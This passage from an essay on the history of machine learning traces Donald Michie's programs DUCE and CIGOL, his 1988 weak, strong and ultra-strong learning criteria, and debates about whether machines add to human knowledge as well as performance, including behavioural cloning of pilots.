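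In its first large trial, DUCE worked on 3,196 examples from the rook ending that Shapiro and Kopec had analysed, with two chess specialists answering its questions. DUCE produced a structure that the specialists could understand and that was similar to Shapiro and Kopec's, but about ten times as large.

The second trial was medical. A neuropsychologist named Russell had diagnosed 227 children with learning disabilities, recording for each whether a particular region of the brain was normal. Each child had taken about a hundred tests. Russell answered 53 questions from DUCE, and the finished rules agreed with his diagnosis in 43 of 48 new cases (90 per cent). An expert system he had built by hand agreed with him in 63 per cent. The DUCE rules took two or three days to make, while the equivalent part of the hand-built system had taken months. Russell considered the groupings clinically significant,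 and they matched types of disability that psychologists already recognised.

Muggleton also ran DUCE on the same data with nobody supervising it. The program accepted every generalisation it produced and gave its concepts arbitrary names. Agreement fell to 25 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin. When Russell supervised, he rejected about ten suggestions for each one he accepted. The expert's judgement was therefore essential here, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from naming the concepts, because Russell also rejected false generalisations.

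CIGOL, the successor to DUCE, is an ILP program. Its name is "logic" spelled backwards because it reverses the steps of a logical proof, starting with particular conclusions and looking for general rules that would lead to them.

Michie and Hayes-Michie print a short session with CIGOL about illegal positions with two kings and a rook. The user enters a position that is illegal because the kings are diagonally next to each other, with the white king on c4, the rook on h1 and the black king on d5. CIGOL can't generalise from one example, so it stores the position. The user then enters a second position, in which both kings have moved up one square, to c5 and d6.

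CIGOL first tries to ignore the difference between the examples. It asks whether a position is always illegal if the white king is on the c-file, the rook on h1 and the black king on the d-file. The user answers no. (With the kings on c1 and d8, for instance, nothing is wrong.) CIGOL stores this answer too and tries something less sweeping. It keeps what the positions have in common and moves the difference into a new relation between the ranks of the two kings. It gives this relation the temporary name `p39` and asks the user what to call it. The user types "adjacent", and CIGOL's program now contains these lines:

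```
illegal(wk(c,A), wr(h,1), bk(d,B)) :- adjacent(A,B).
adjacent(4,5).
adjacent(5,6).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", so the first line makes a position of this kind illegal if the rank of the white king, A, is adjacent to the rank of the black king, B. The other two lines list the only pairs that CIGOL has encountered so far. No one had supplied the relation beforehand, and Michie saw this as the important advance over earlier systems, in which people had to design the basic concepts.

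### Why the name matters

The computer would work equally well with the name `p39`, but a familiar name lets a reader treat the whole definition as one item, as the headings in structured induction do. It also lets people talk about the concept, as Roycroft could talk about the box. Michie and Hayes-Michie noted that the right name depends on the subject, and that the same relation might be called "successor" in another field.

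The name can also mislead, because readers infer much more from it than the program contains. Anyone who knows the word "adjacent" will assume that rank 6 is adjacent to rank 7, and that if 4 is adjacent to 5 then 5 is adjacent to 4. CIGOL has neither fact. In this session both assumptions happen to be true, so the name helps readers fill in a partly defined concept. If a different relation had held for 4 and 5 and for 5 and 6, the same name could have led readers to believe something false.

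Muggleton added a check on whether a new concept reflects a real pattern in the examples. CIGOL compares the number of bits needed to write down the examples with the number needed to write down the proposed explanation and whatever else is required to recover the examples from it. The chance of shortening random data by k bits is at most 1 in 2 to the power k, so a saving of ten bits would happen by accident less than once in a thousand times.

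He tried this on simple facts about a lamp. The user entered examples in which a board was brightly lit when close to the lamp and dimly lit when far away. CIGOL proposed that illumination falls as distance increases, and the user agreed. After similar examples with a globe, it grouped the board and the globe under a new concept, which the user called "opaque". Examples with heat instead of light led to another concept that covered both heat and light, which the user called "radiation".

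The check does not test whether a person will understand the concept. "Opaque" was only a list of two objects until somebody who knew some physics saw what they might have in common. The user who typed "adjacent" knew chess, and Russell already knew the disabilities that DUCE's groupings resembled. In each case the program arrived at an idea that its user could recognise. This is useful for getting unspoken knowledge on to paper, but in an ultra-complex domain there may be no one who can recognise the idea. In the longest reply about the queen ending, the writer had raised this difficulty, suggesting that the computer might have used manoeuvres that would have gone unnoticed because they were new to chess.

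Michie and Hayes-Michie had hoped to develop programs that found concepts in such domains and taught them to experts. Because no laboratory they knew of had tried to extract complete concepts from raw data, they began with an easy case, the illegal rook positions. CIGOL therefore never had to explain to a chess master a concept that had no name in chess.

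## 1988: three criteria for machine learning

In 1988 Michie turned his hopes for programs like CIGOL into a general standard. He set out three separate criteria in "Machine learning in the next five years", a paper for the Third European Working Session on Learning (pages 107 to 122 of the proceedings). He wanted a learning program to get better at its task, to state what it had learned, and to state it in a form that people could use.

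According to Kalkanis and Conroy's survey of induction, Michie expected in 1988 that induction would become routine commercial practice in very complex fields, where any knowledge that people supplied would be incomplete and unreliable. Two years later he thought this was already happening. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) described what he believed was the largest expert system in the world, which the company Brainware had installed for Siemens. It had more than 30,000 rules, far too many to collect by interview. He wrote that every profitable AI company he knew of relied on structured induction, and that several clients were gaining millions of dollars a year.

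These figures come from an advocate of the method, but they suggest that the commercial forecast was good. As with the nuclear fuel rules at Westinghouse, the profits don't show that anyone learned anything. Michie's three criteria distinguish commercial success from teaching people something.

### The wording

A system meets the weak criterion if it uses a sample of data to improve its performance on later data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also be able to communicate what it has learned in "explicit symbolic form". Lavrač, Džeroski and Numao (1999) limited their survey of ILP to techniques that satisfied this requirement. The ultra-strong criterion also requires the symbolic form to be operationally effective, meaning that a person can use it to do the task.

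Researchers now usually cite a more demanding version. The machine must teach people what it has learned, and they must then do better than people who have studied only the training data. Suppose people score 60 per cent on a task before any instruction and 80 per cent after reading the machine's rules, while others who spend the same time studying the training data reach 85 per cent. The readers could use the rules and improved, so the machine meets the criterion as Michie phrased it, but it fails the newer version because the people who studied the data did better.

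Muggleton's group probably added the comparison when it restated the criteria in 2018 for an experiment of its own. The group did not always include it. The slides *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, cover the same work but attribute to Michie only the requirement that people perform better after studying the machine's hypotheses. Ai and colleagues also describe the criterion as a measurable improvement after people receive the machine's theory.

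Michie's group had carried out about half of the experiment that the newer version requires. At the end of 1988, Michie and Hayes-Michie were planning to test whether teenagers who knew nothing about chess could work out the concept of an illegal rook position from examples. *An Experimental Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Formalisms* (Muggleton, Bain and colleagues, 1989) then compared people with programs on this problem. Michie's group did not test people who had first read a program's rules, and nobody seems to have documented such a trial for almost thirty years.

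The comparison improves the criterion because people get better at most tasks with practice, and a higher score after reading some rules may come mostly from practice.

### Rival definitions of learning

Most AI researchers in the early 1980s defined learning by performance. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, held that a system had learned if some change in it let it do better the next time it faced the same or a similar task. Michie's weak criterion is similar, but requires the improvement to come from data.

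Scott rejected Simon's definition in *Learning*, a paper for the 1983 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. A new blade makes a razor shave better, but changing the blade isn't learning. People also learn things that don't improve anything they do, and Scott gave an example by telling his readers that he was born on a Tuesday. A visitor who happens to notice the public library in an unfamiliar town may never use the information, or may have to direct someone there five minutes later. Either way, the visitor learned where the library was when they noticed it.

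Scott also discussed Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which got worse at beating strong opponents when it learned from games against weak ones. It had still learned how to beat weak players. The weak criterion avoids the razor blade problem, since no data are involved, but Samuel's program is as much a problem for it as for Simon's definition, because whether the program improved depends on which opponents the tester chooses.

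Scott proposed instead that learning is "the organization of experience". A system learns when it builds a record of its dealings with its environment that it can later retrieve and interpret. Like Michie's higher criteria, this definition concerns knowledge as well as performance, but only the system itself has to be able to interpret the record. Samuel's program kept its record as a set of coefficients, the numbers that weighted each feature of a position. Scott argued that these amounted to a model of how the opponent played, and doubted that many people would realise this on a single reading of Samuel's paper. The strong criterion would have required the program to state explicitly what it had learned about its opponents.

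Simon also doubted whether machines needed to learn at all, because human learning is slow and a programmer can copy knowledge from one computer to another. Scott replied that some expertise is too hard for anyone to write down, so a machine may have to acquire it by experience, but it can then be copied to a thousand other machines. People can't copy expertise this way, so each human expert has to repeat the slow process of learning it, unless the machine can put its expertise into a form that shortens that process, as the ultra-strong criterion requires.

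Ryszard Michalski, whose soya bean rules Michie admired, wanted learned descriptions to resemble those that a human expert might produce from the same cases. This is closer to the ultra-strong criterion, and more convenient, because an expert can judge the resemblance without testing pupils. However, it favours ideas that experts already have. Before Roycroft studied the two bishops' ending, no published account of it contained his "box". A program that discovered the box would have described the ending differently from the experts of the day, but it would have met Michie's criterion if players could use the description to win.

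### One chess ending in three forms

The ending that Shapiro analysed with Danny Kopec is a good test case for the criteria. White has a pawn one step from promotion, Black has a rook, and the task is to decide whether White wins. Michie returned to this ending in 1995 to compare a single decision tree with a structured set of rules, both built from the same 36 basic attributes. A neural network could provide a third solution to compare.

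A small network might feed the 36 attributes into 20 intermediate units and combine their outputs into a verdict. It would have 740 weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. If it improved with training until it judged every position correctly, it would clearly meet the weak criterion. Anyone could print out the 740 numbers, and numbers are symbols of a sort. But an entry such as "input 14 to unit 6: −0.83" is not a claim about chess that a player could confirm or dispute. The network would therefore fail the strong criterion, if "explicit" means that the parts of a statement have their own meaning.

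The single decision tree has 83 nodes. It meets the strong criterion, because each node is a definite question about the position and a player can trace any verdict back through the answers. Michie called it "an end-game theory for Martians" and considered it useless to people. A patient person with the tree on paper could still use it to judge any position, just as they could look up a move in a printed table, so whether the tree is operationally effective depends on whether the person may keep the paper. Muggleton's group later settled this by having people study a program briefly and then apply it without seeing it again, a test hardly anyone would pass with an 83-node tree.

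The structured version adds eight intermediate concepts, which the chess expert named. According to its top-level rule, White wins if White can safely capture the rook. White also wins if none of the following is true:

- there is a simple way to delay the pawn's promotion;
- a black piece controls the promotion square;
- the white king is in stalemate;
- there is a good delayed threat of a skewer (an attack on a valuable piece that has to move and expose another piece behind it).

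The conditions about delay and skewers have their own rules at lower levels. Endgame specialists who questioned the system had the impression that its grasp of this small subject exceeded theirs at every level. That impression makes the system the best candidate of the three for the ultra-strong criterion, but Michie reported no test of whether the specialists judged positions better afterwards.

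Weights are sometimes as easy to use as rules. Doctors and midwives assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up zero, one or two points for each of five signs, such as heart rate and breathing. This is a small table of weights that people use in their heads. If a machine learned a score like this from data, it could meet the ultra-strong criterion as well as any set of rules. The chess network fails the criterion because it has 740 weights and its intermediate units don't represent anything a player recognises.

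Michie also described a case from drug design in which people made a program's explicit but unwieldy output usable. An ILP program analysed 55 compounds that act against a bacterial enzyme and produced 59 rules about what makes one drug better than another. The researchers picked out the most common features and condensed the rules by hand into seven. These were easier to understand and predicted with an accuracy of about 85 per cent, compared with about 67 per cent each for ILP, neural networks and statistical regression without such help.

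On its own, the program met at most the strong criterion, since people made its rules usable. But they could do so only because the rules were explicit. Meeting the strong criterion therefore has some value even when a machine can't teach, because people can correct and simplify explicit rules.

### Teaching without symbols

Since the ultra-strong criterion includes the strong one, a machine that teaches only by examples or pictures can't meet it, however much its pupils learn. In the earlier race between a black king and a white pawn on a4, with Black to move, a machine could show a pupil that a king on f5 catches the pawn and a king on g5 doesn't, and continue with similar pairs. The pupil might soon judge new positions correctly without ever hearing about the imaginary square. By Michie's definition, this machine would still rank no higher than one that had taught nobody.

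This is an awkward result for Michie, who had stressed that experts train their apprentices mostly with well-chosen examples. In the 1988 report, he and Hayes-Michie proposed software that would combine expertise in a subject with expertise in how to "instil" it into a human partner. They also looked for ways to generate the examples a "perfect tutor" would choose, although their pupils in that experiment were programs. Other researchers later developed methods, known as "machine teaching", for choosing the best examples for a given learner. Ai and colleagues note that some tutoring systems use these methods to teach people.

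A defender of the criterion can reply that what a pupil learns from examples depends too much on which ones happen to be used. If the pawn is on a4 in every example, a pupil may conclude that the king always has to reach the e-file. With the pawn on a5 this is wrong, because the square is smaller and the king has to reach the d-file. The pupil and the machine may both miss the mistake until such a position comes up, whereas someone could have checked a written rule directly.

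A machine that taught only by example might also produce more experts who, as Michie put it in 1990, cannot answer the question "What did you do in order to get that right?" They would be good at the task, but they could teach it to apprentices only by example, and nobody could examine the skill on paper.

Both arguments are good reasons to want explicit statements, but they don't show that teaching by example isn't teaching. Ai and colleagues cite psychological research in which learners often got nothing from verbal information unless it was tied to a specific problem, but learned very well from practice combined with explicit explanation. A machine meant to teach should probably use both examples and explicit explanations.

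A defender could also interpret "symbolic" more broadly. A chess diagram with the square drawn on it follows fixed conventions and makes a claim that anyone can check, so it could count as an explicit statement. This interpretation includes some pictures but still excludes a machine that teaches only through examples, such as a series of unmarked positions.

It would be simpler to grade the three achievements separately. A machine could then get credit for teaching people without ever stating a rule, or for stating explicit rules that nobody had yet managed to learn. Separate grades would also help with a system like KARDIO, which might teach a cardiologist a great deal but doesn't meet even the weak criterion, because its rules about heart rhythms came from a model of the heart and not from a sample of data. It makes sense for a definition of machine *learning* to exclude KARDIO, but that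 is a poor reason to give the system no credit for teaching.

### Who has to learn

Whether a machine can teach something also depends on the pupil. A club player can use the rule about White's pawn because they already know the word "skewer". A beginner would first need to learn what a skewer is and how to spot one, and a grandmaster may already judge these positions so well that the rule makes no difference. The same program could meet the ultra-strong criterion with club players but fail it with beginners and grandmasters.

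The comparison with people who study the data alone depends on how those people see the data. In the problem of the illegal rook positions, untrained people found no pattern in rows of six numbers, so almost any readable rule would help them. If chess players saw the same examples as diagrams, many would quickly notice that the illegal positions had touching kings or a black king in check. A machine's rule would then add little, and the machine could fail the test even though it had learned the same rule from the same examples in both cases.

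The obvious reply is to specify the pupils and the form of the data, much as a textbook is written for readers with a certain background. Muggleton and his colleagues did this in 2018 by defining a program's comprehensibility for a given group of people. The result depends on the people chosen, but an experiment can still establish it.

Some obstacles are also much the same for everyone, such as an 83-node tree, which overloads the short-term memory of a master as well as a beginner. Jean Hayes Michie found evidence of such a general effect with a puzzle that Michalski had invented, in which people tell eastbound trains from westbound ones by features such as the shapes of their cars and loads. She measured the size of a rule by counting its symbols. In results that Michie reported in 1995, while the experiments were still under way, people broadly ranked larger rules as more complex and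 took longer to apply them. Researchers can thus partly predict how hard a rule will be before they recruit any pupils. But a symbol count doesn't measure how familiar the concepts in a rule are, so researchers can't use it to predict whether a particular reader will know what a skewer is.

The choice of pupils matters even more if the aim is to add to what people collectively know. A program that taught beginners to recognise illegal rook positions could meet either version of the ultra-strong criterion, even though chess players already know the rule. To contribute something new, a machine would have to teach people who already know the subject as well as anyone does, and neither version requires that.

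## 1991: the stock of software and the stock of knowledge

Michie's 1988 criteria assess one machine with one group of pupils. In his 1991 article, "Machine Intelligence and the Human Window", the phrases "stock of software" and "stock of knowledge" suggest totals that build up over time. Ai and colleagues summarise the article's point in two sentences. They report that Michie stressed that an intelligent machine should outperform people and also be able to interact with them and transfer knowledge to them, and so contribute to both stocks. They quote the two phrases but give neither Michie's definitions nor his reasons, so readers have to infer his reasons from his other writings of the period.

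Michie and Hayes-Michie had drawn a similar contrast at the start of their 1988 report. "Knowledge lies all around us in the brains of experts," they wrote, and "potential knowledge" of even greater mass and quality lies in the world's databases. They thought nobody could mine the databases for meaning except through statistical correlations, which they considered weak and uncertain. They thus already treated a table that no one understands as potential knowledge.

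### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument for wanting both stocks to grow might go like this:

1. A program can do a task perfectly although nobody understands how. (This is Michie's.)
2. A program of that kind adds to what a society can get done, but it leaves people no better at the task themselves. (This is a reconstruction.)
3. People need understanding of their own to supervise machines, repair them, extend them to new problems and teach other people. (Michie argued for each of these somewhere, but the list is a reconstruction.)
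4. People should therefore judge machine learning by what it adds to both stocks. (Michie wanted both contributions. Making them a standard of judgement is a reconstruction, though it is close to his 1988 criteria.)

Thompson's table had convinced Michie that performance can exist without understanding. This also happens in people, and in *Lighthill 17 years on* Michie borrowed an example from the psychologist Michael Posner. A skilled typist can type the alphabet in a few seconds, almost without error. Asked to fill in a blank diagram of the keyboard, the same typist needs several minutes, is likely to make mistakes, and often finds a letter only by trying to type it and noticing where the finger would go. The skill belongs in the stock of knowledge because the typist has it and can use it, but it is an insecure part of the stock because the typist can't write it down for anyone else.

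People can learn something from a program's answers alone, so the claim that software by itself leaves them no better at a task needs a qualification. Chess players learned from Thompson's database that two bishops beat a knight, without anyone explaining the moves. That result is a tiny part of what the database contains.

On supervision, Michie relied on the safety argument he had been making since the 1970s. Michie and Hayes-Michie repeated it in 1988, and gave the name "principle of symmetry" to their requirement that rules be readable by both computers and people. On repair, Muggleton and Michie complained in 1996 that users generally could not ask a program what one of its actions was for, that failures were hard to track down, and that a program unable to take in corrections would repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Unlike the ordinary software they were complaining about, a program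 that a machine has induced from examples may never have had an author who understood it.

Michie's best example of why extending a program requires understanding is a computer game, although he used it to make a point about imitation. The player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and scores mainly by steering the cart across the middle of the track as often as possible. A learning program built a decision tree from recordings of an expert's play. As Michie described it in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, the tree kept the cart near the middle, as the expert did, but balanced the pole more steadily. Its wobbles were too small to carry the cart across the middle, so it scored badly. Anyone who knows the aim of the game can see what to change, but the tree contained only the expert's responses and nothing about the aim.

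Teaching doesn't seem to be an independent reason. People have to understand a subject to teach it in words, but they need to teach it only if somebody has a use for the understanding or values it for its own sake.

A program can add to both stocks without people understanding every part of it. Michie accepted black boxes "at the lowest levels" of the theories that machines construct, but not above a certain level. He gave no rule for finding that level, but Shapiro's chess system suggests that a black box does little harm where people can easily do the same job themselves or check the result. For example, a player who uses the system's rule about skewers doesn't need to know how the program works out which squares a king attacks, because the player can see those squares on the board.

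### What follows from calling them stocks

A stock is the amount of something at a given moment, like the water in a reservoir, and it changes as things flow in and out. Michie may not have developed this comparison, but it helps show changes that an accuracy score leaves out.

The stock of knowledge can grow when somebody learns something new, as Roycroft did when he worked out the "box" that two bishops form, or when more people learn something already known. An extra person who understands the box adds more than an extra copy of a program does, because that person may teach the box differently or see something in it that Roycroft missed. The copy adds almost nothing except insurance against losing the original.

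Both stocks decay. Software can stop working even if nobody has changed it, as happened to Michie's own group. When the Turing Institute moved Shapiro's program for playing the two-bishops ending to newer computers, it failed because the new machines stored the bytes of a number in a different order and Shapiro had used some non-standard programming tricks. Debugging took about five months, according to Michie and Hayes-Michie. The stock of software depended here on the stock of knowledge, because the program was only worth keeping if somebody could work out how it had been written.

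Knowledge decays when people forget, retire or leave. Michie described a loss of this kind in 1990, though not in these terms. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led to a collapse in funding for British AI research. Michie's department had recently listed nearly 80 papers, books and theses from the previous five years. Those survived, but many of the researchers went abroad, and the most gifted were the most likely to go. Michie was not a neutral witness, but Britain plausibly lost knowledge that could not be recovered from the publications.

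The stock of knowledge can also shrink because the stock of software grows. In 1995 Michie printed a list of successful expert systems from Novacast, a small Swedish company. One system, with more than 150 modules and about 3,000 rules, guided officials through value added tax so that inexperienced assessors could make expert assessments. The list gave its benefit as a large reduction in the long and costly training that assessors had needed, and Michie printed this without comment. If assessors follow the program's advice without learning the subject, fewer people will know how to make an expert assessment, even though more assessments reach that standard.

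Another system on the list controlled the removal of nitrogen from waste water in the town of Ronneby. New operators trained on it by setting up imaginary situations and trying out different responses. Novacast had used the same software to build both systems from experts' examples. Whether people learn from a program therefore depends partly on what their employers want from it, and people can use a readable program without learning from it.

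A loss of knowledge can take a long time to show. Suppose a country has 1,000 tax assessors with careers of 30 years, so that about 33 retire and must be replaced each year. If software lets the country train only 11 of the replacements fully and give the other 22 a short course, about 780 fully trained assessors remain after ten years and 330 after thirty. The assessments could stay just as good throughout, so a manager who looked only at performance would see nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, and it would take experiments to find out how much skill people lose when they rely on machines.

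### Does knowledge need a knower?

The argument so far assumes that knowledge has to be in somebody's head, which the philosopher Karl Popper denied. In "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", a lecture from 1967, he argued that theories, problems and arguments exist in their own right once people have produced them, and that knowledge in this objective sense doesn't depend on anybody knowing it. One of his examples was a book of logarithms that a computer calculates and prints. Popper counted each figure in it as knowledge, even if nobody ever looks at it. By this standard, Thompson's table was part of the stock of knowledge before anyone had played against it.

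Popper supported his view with a thought experiment in which people lose all their machines and tools and forget everything they have learned, but keep their libraries and the ability to learn from them. Civilisation could recover, though only after much suffering. If they lose the libraries too, recovery would take thousands of years. Popper concluded that the contents of books matter independently of what anyone knows.

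But the books help in this story only because people can learn from them. If the surviving library held only endgame tables and the printed weights of neural networks, the survivors could look up chess moves and do a great deal of arithmetic, but would find it very hard to rebuild anything. Popper thought that a book has to be something a reader could understand, even if no reader ever does. This brings him quite close to Michie and Hayes-Michie, who write of "potential knowledge", and much of the disagreement is about what to call a table that nobody has read.

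Popper is right that such a table can be worth having. Records differ in how much work it takes to turn them into something a person can use. McCarthy's argument about the dominoes takes half a minute, while Roycroft spent months on the two bishops. If Michie's claim is about this amount of work, it doesn't matter whether we call the unread table knowledge.

### Depending on people and depending on machines

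Everyone already relies on knowledge that only other people have. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig suggested that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it. He also argued that deferring to an expert is often more rational than thinking for oneself. By the same reasoning, physicists who accept each other's numbers could arguably accept a machine's.

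The survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* objects to discoveries "that humans must accept on authority". But as Hardwig argued, scientists accept most of what they know on authority, so this can't be the whole complaint. A better complaint is that with some machines, nobody can explain the result. In the physics collaboration, somebody had worked out each number, and a doubtful colleague could go through the calculation with that person. At Toronto, the masters asked Thompson to explain his table's defence, and he couldn't.

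Michie can't take this point very far, since he also insisted that experts are unable to explain much of what they do. People trust such experts because of their record, and a machine can have a good record too. But when a case is unlike the earlier ones, someone has to judge whether the record is still a guide. Several human experts can at least compare their judgements and argue about the case, whereas with an opaque program people may have nothing to discuss except its output.

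Hardwig's example therefore counts against requiring all users to understand their machines. It doesn't count against Michie if he only wanted somebody to understand them, and the physics paper is a good model of how a group can share the work of understanding.

### Science too large for anyone to follow

The case is harder if nobody could hold even a share of the reasons. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that computers have taken science beyond the powers of the human mind, so human abilities can no longer be the measure of scientific knowledge. He later called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. Some computer simulations are opaque to everyone because of their size. A desktop computer that performs 100 billion operations a second can complete 10<sup>15</sup> in under three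 hours. At the estimated human rate of 18 a second, a person would need about 1.8 million years.

Michie knew by 1989 that people might be unable to understand some machine solutions. That year he gave a lecture in Edmonton on the last day of the world computer chess championship there (Michie, 1989). His topics included machine strategies that may not be explainable, "limits to graspability of solutions" and a "complexity impasse", and they extended from chess to the prediction of proteins. So when he wrote about the two stocks in 1991, he probably did not think that every result a machine could reach had an explanation people could understand.

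People can understand something about a result without following every operation that produced it. A meteorologist can't redo a forecast by hand, but may know the physical equations behind it and the kinds of weather the model tends to get wrong. Muggleton and Michie wanted programmers to design software for this kind of understanding. Their "duality principle" calls for an efficient lower layer that does the computing, connected to an upper layer of logical statements that people can question while the program is running.

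Their example was an electronic diary. A user has a meeting every Thursday, except on public holidays and on a child's birthday. The user clicks on a few right dates and a few wrong ones. An ILP program then induces the rule, and the diary displays it in English for the user to confirm. Ordinary code, which the user never needs to see, still draws the calendar and does the date arithmetic.

This accepts Humphreys's point about the lower layer while keeping the upper one within human reach. The diary is an easy case, though, because the user already knows what a holiday and a birthday are. Muggleton and Michie also set a strict standard, calling an interaction intelligible only if the concepts the machine uses in it stay logically equivalent to some of the person's own, with both sets free to grow. A meteorologist's rule of thumb about when to distrust a model doesn't meet that standard, because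 it isn't equivalent to anything in the model. The "real or imaginary" patterns that one of Roycroft's correspondents proposed to teach for the queen ending wouldn't have met it either.

Such approximations are still worth knowing. If parts of science are too complex for people to understand exactly, the stock of knowledge will have to include many rough rules, along with some idea of where each fails. Humphreys's argument therefore means that Michie's 1984 guarantee of readable programs can't hold in every case, but it isn't a reason for people to stop trying to learn what they can.

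### The price of learning

Some things people could learn may not be worth their time. Most players will never meet the ending Roycroft studied, and someone with access to the database can look up the right moves immediately.

Michie knew how expensive experts' time was. He wrote that getting specialists to spend time on software was like persuading water to flow uphill, which can be done but needs pumping. When he was technical director of a software company, its contracts usually specified how many hours a month the client's specialist had to give to the project. The specialist spent those hours teaching the machine. A client that also wanted the machine to teach its specialists would have to pay for more hours, and might reasonably ask what it would get in return.

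The answer depends on how many people have to learn. If 10,000 people use a program and it takes 200 hours to learn what it does, teaching all of them takes two million hours. Teaching twenty specialists takes 4,000 hours, or 0.2 per cent as much. Even that may be too much for a program that chooses chess moves, but if the program controls a steel mill, avoiding a single shutdown might save more money than the teaching costs.

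Unemployment gave Michie another reason for teaching people, besides the need to look after machines. He blamed information technology for part of the unemployment in advanced countries, because it had destabilised unskilled work, and he wanted it to help repair the damage. In 1994 he, Jean Hayes Michie and the film-maker Rupert Macnee founded the Human-Computer Learning Foundation, a charity that aimed to use machine learning to help people train themselves in new skills. Unemployment is a good reason to use machines as teachers, but a weaker reason to teach people a skill that a machine has just mastered, since an employer who has the machine may no longer want to pay for that skill.

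### How many people have to understand

Not everyone needs to understand the machines they depend on. Hardwig's physicists do their work without understanding each other's, and it would take enormous effort for everyone to understand these machines.

A much easier policy is to keep what a machine has learned in a readable form and leave it until somebody needs it. Popper's libraries work like this, and it is sensible for a rule that takes a minute to learn, but it fails for operators who have to act at once. Even an explicit record may also be less readable than its makers believe, as with Quinlan's 177-node tree. Nobody knows whether a record will help in an emergency until somebody has learned from it.

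Michie's claim is most defensible as a requirement that some experts understand what a machine has learned wherever its mistakes would be serious or other people will build on its results. Several experts are needed, because one may retire, and they need to train successors. Where the machine's methods are too complex to grasp, the experts should at least know when it is likely to go wrong. For everything else, a readable record is enough if someone has tried learning from it.

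Producing such experts takes more than an accurate and readable program. Novacast's list includes a system at the Central Hospital in Karlstad that predicted whether breast cancer would return within five years of surgery. It induced its rules from about 180 cases and was about 80 per cent accurate, compared with 40 per cent for medical specialists. The specialists' score is strangely low for a question with two possible answers, so the company may have measured accuracy in some other way. The specialists preferred the induced rules because they could read them, and so understand and validate them. By 1995 the hospital had been using the system for about two years. Michie gave no figure for how well the specialists could by then predict a recurrence without it, so his account does not show whether the stock of knowledge had grown.

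## 1989 to 2016: performance becomes the measure

Someone could have collected the missing figure from Karlstad without much difficulty by asking the specialists to judge one set of old cases before they read the rules and a different set afterwards. But when Muggleton and colleagues published their own trial in 2018, they knew of no earlier attempt to put any learning program to the ultra-strong test. They explain that researchers can quickly measure a program's accuracy by running it on cases it hasn't seen, but nobody had a working definition of how well people comprehend what it has learned.

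The definition of learning also no longer required comprehension. According to Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook, a program learns if its performance on some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. Mitchell left the measure open, so a researcher could have chosen the test scores of people the program had taught. Most researchers chose the program's own accuracy, and so applied only Michie's weak criterion.

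The lack of a definition can only be part of the explanation. The definition that Muggleton's group eventually adopted relies on a test in which people study a program, put it away and answer questions about new cases. Michie's group could have run such a test in 1989, when it already had people and programs working on the same chess problem. Recruiting participants has become easier since then, and slides by Muggleton and colleagues mention Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where researchers can pay people to do small tasks. But psychologists had been recruiting students for decades. It seems more likely that researchers saw little need for a trial because they already had other signs of success, such as accuracy, profits or a journal paper.

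### Copying pilots

Part of Michie's work in these years dealt with skills that people exercise too quickly to describe. Sammut (2013), in *The Child Machine vs the World Brain*, credits him with the name "behavioural cloning" for a method that records a skilled operator's actions, together with the state of the equipment at the time, and uses an induction program to find rules that connect the two. Michie and R. A. Chambers had tried something similar with pole balancing in 1969. They pointed out that the copy could outperform its trainer because it took the action that the person's record favoured in each situation, so occasional slips averaged out.

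In 1992 Michie, Claude Sammut and two colleagues applied the method to a flight simulator. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes how three people each flew the same route thirty times, from take-off through two turns to landing. The simulator logged up to 1,000 control actions per flight, about 90,000 altogether. The researchers divided the route into seven stages and used Quinlan's program C4.5 to induce four decision trees for each stage, one per control, so an autopilot copied from one person consisted of 28 trees. It flew very smoothly, without the spurious movements and late corrections in the human logs.

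Some of the trees are easy to read. One pilot's elevator rule for take-off is, in effect, to pull back hard on the stick once the plane is moving, and to level the stick when the nose has risen past 4 degrees. The nose ends up at about 11 degrees because the researchers had given the autopilot a delay like a human pilot's. A learner could easily mistake 4 degrees for the angle to aim at. The rules for turning were so complex that Bain and Sammut had to simplify them greatly for print.

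Bain and Sammut call the early clones "brittle and difficult to understand". Like the pole-balancing tree, the clones contained nothing about goals. A clone could therefore fail completely in an unfamiliar situation, and a reader could not see what its actions were for. Researchers then had programs learn the goals separately. Isaac and Sammut's *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (2003) described the resulting clones as robust, reusable and readable, though "readable" was the builders' own judgment.

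Michie also wanted to use such models for teaching. *Simulator-mediated acquisition of a dynamic control skill* (Michie and Michie, 1998) discussed a computer coach that would use a stored model of a skill to speed up training. It would have to tell the learner what to do next, what to watch for and what had gone wrong. The proposed coach was closer to the ultra-strong criterion than anything else in the cloning work. It would also have suited a controlled trial, in which some learners had the coach and others only practised.

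### Programs tested without people

In 1995 Michie complained that machine learning was preoccupied with "free-standing performance", meaning what a program achieves without human help. He imagined purists defending this focus by comparing themselves to chemists. A chemist tests a new compound in pure form, they would say, so a researcher should test an algorithm "uncontaminated by human interaction". Michie replied that the comparison suited only one phase of chemistry, because once biochemistry developed, chemists had to bring their reagents and living cells together.

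The drug design project gives the purists some support, since the rules that people had condensed by hand were much more accurate than the program's own, and most of that gain may have been due to the people. But a researcher who wants to know whether a program helps people has to include people in the test. The researcher can isolate the program's contribution by showing its output to one group and not to another.

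Michie also said that universities neglected structured induction partly because, unlike companies, they could not secure a specialist's time by contract. In 1990 he described a split between AI's cognitive scientists and its knowledge engineers, which he blamed on the Lighthill report. This split may be another reason for the neglect, since a trial with human learners needs both kinds of expertise. Michie's own group had both, however, because Jean Hayes Michie was a cognitive psychologist.

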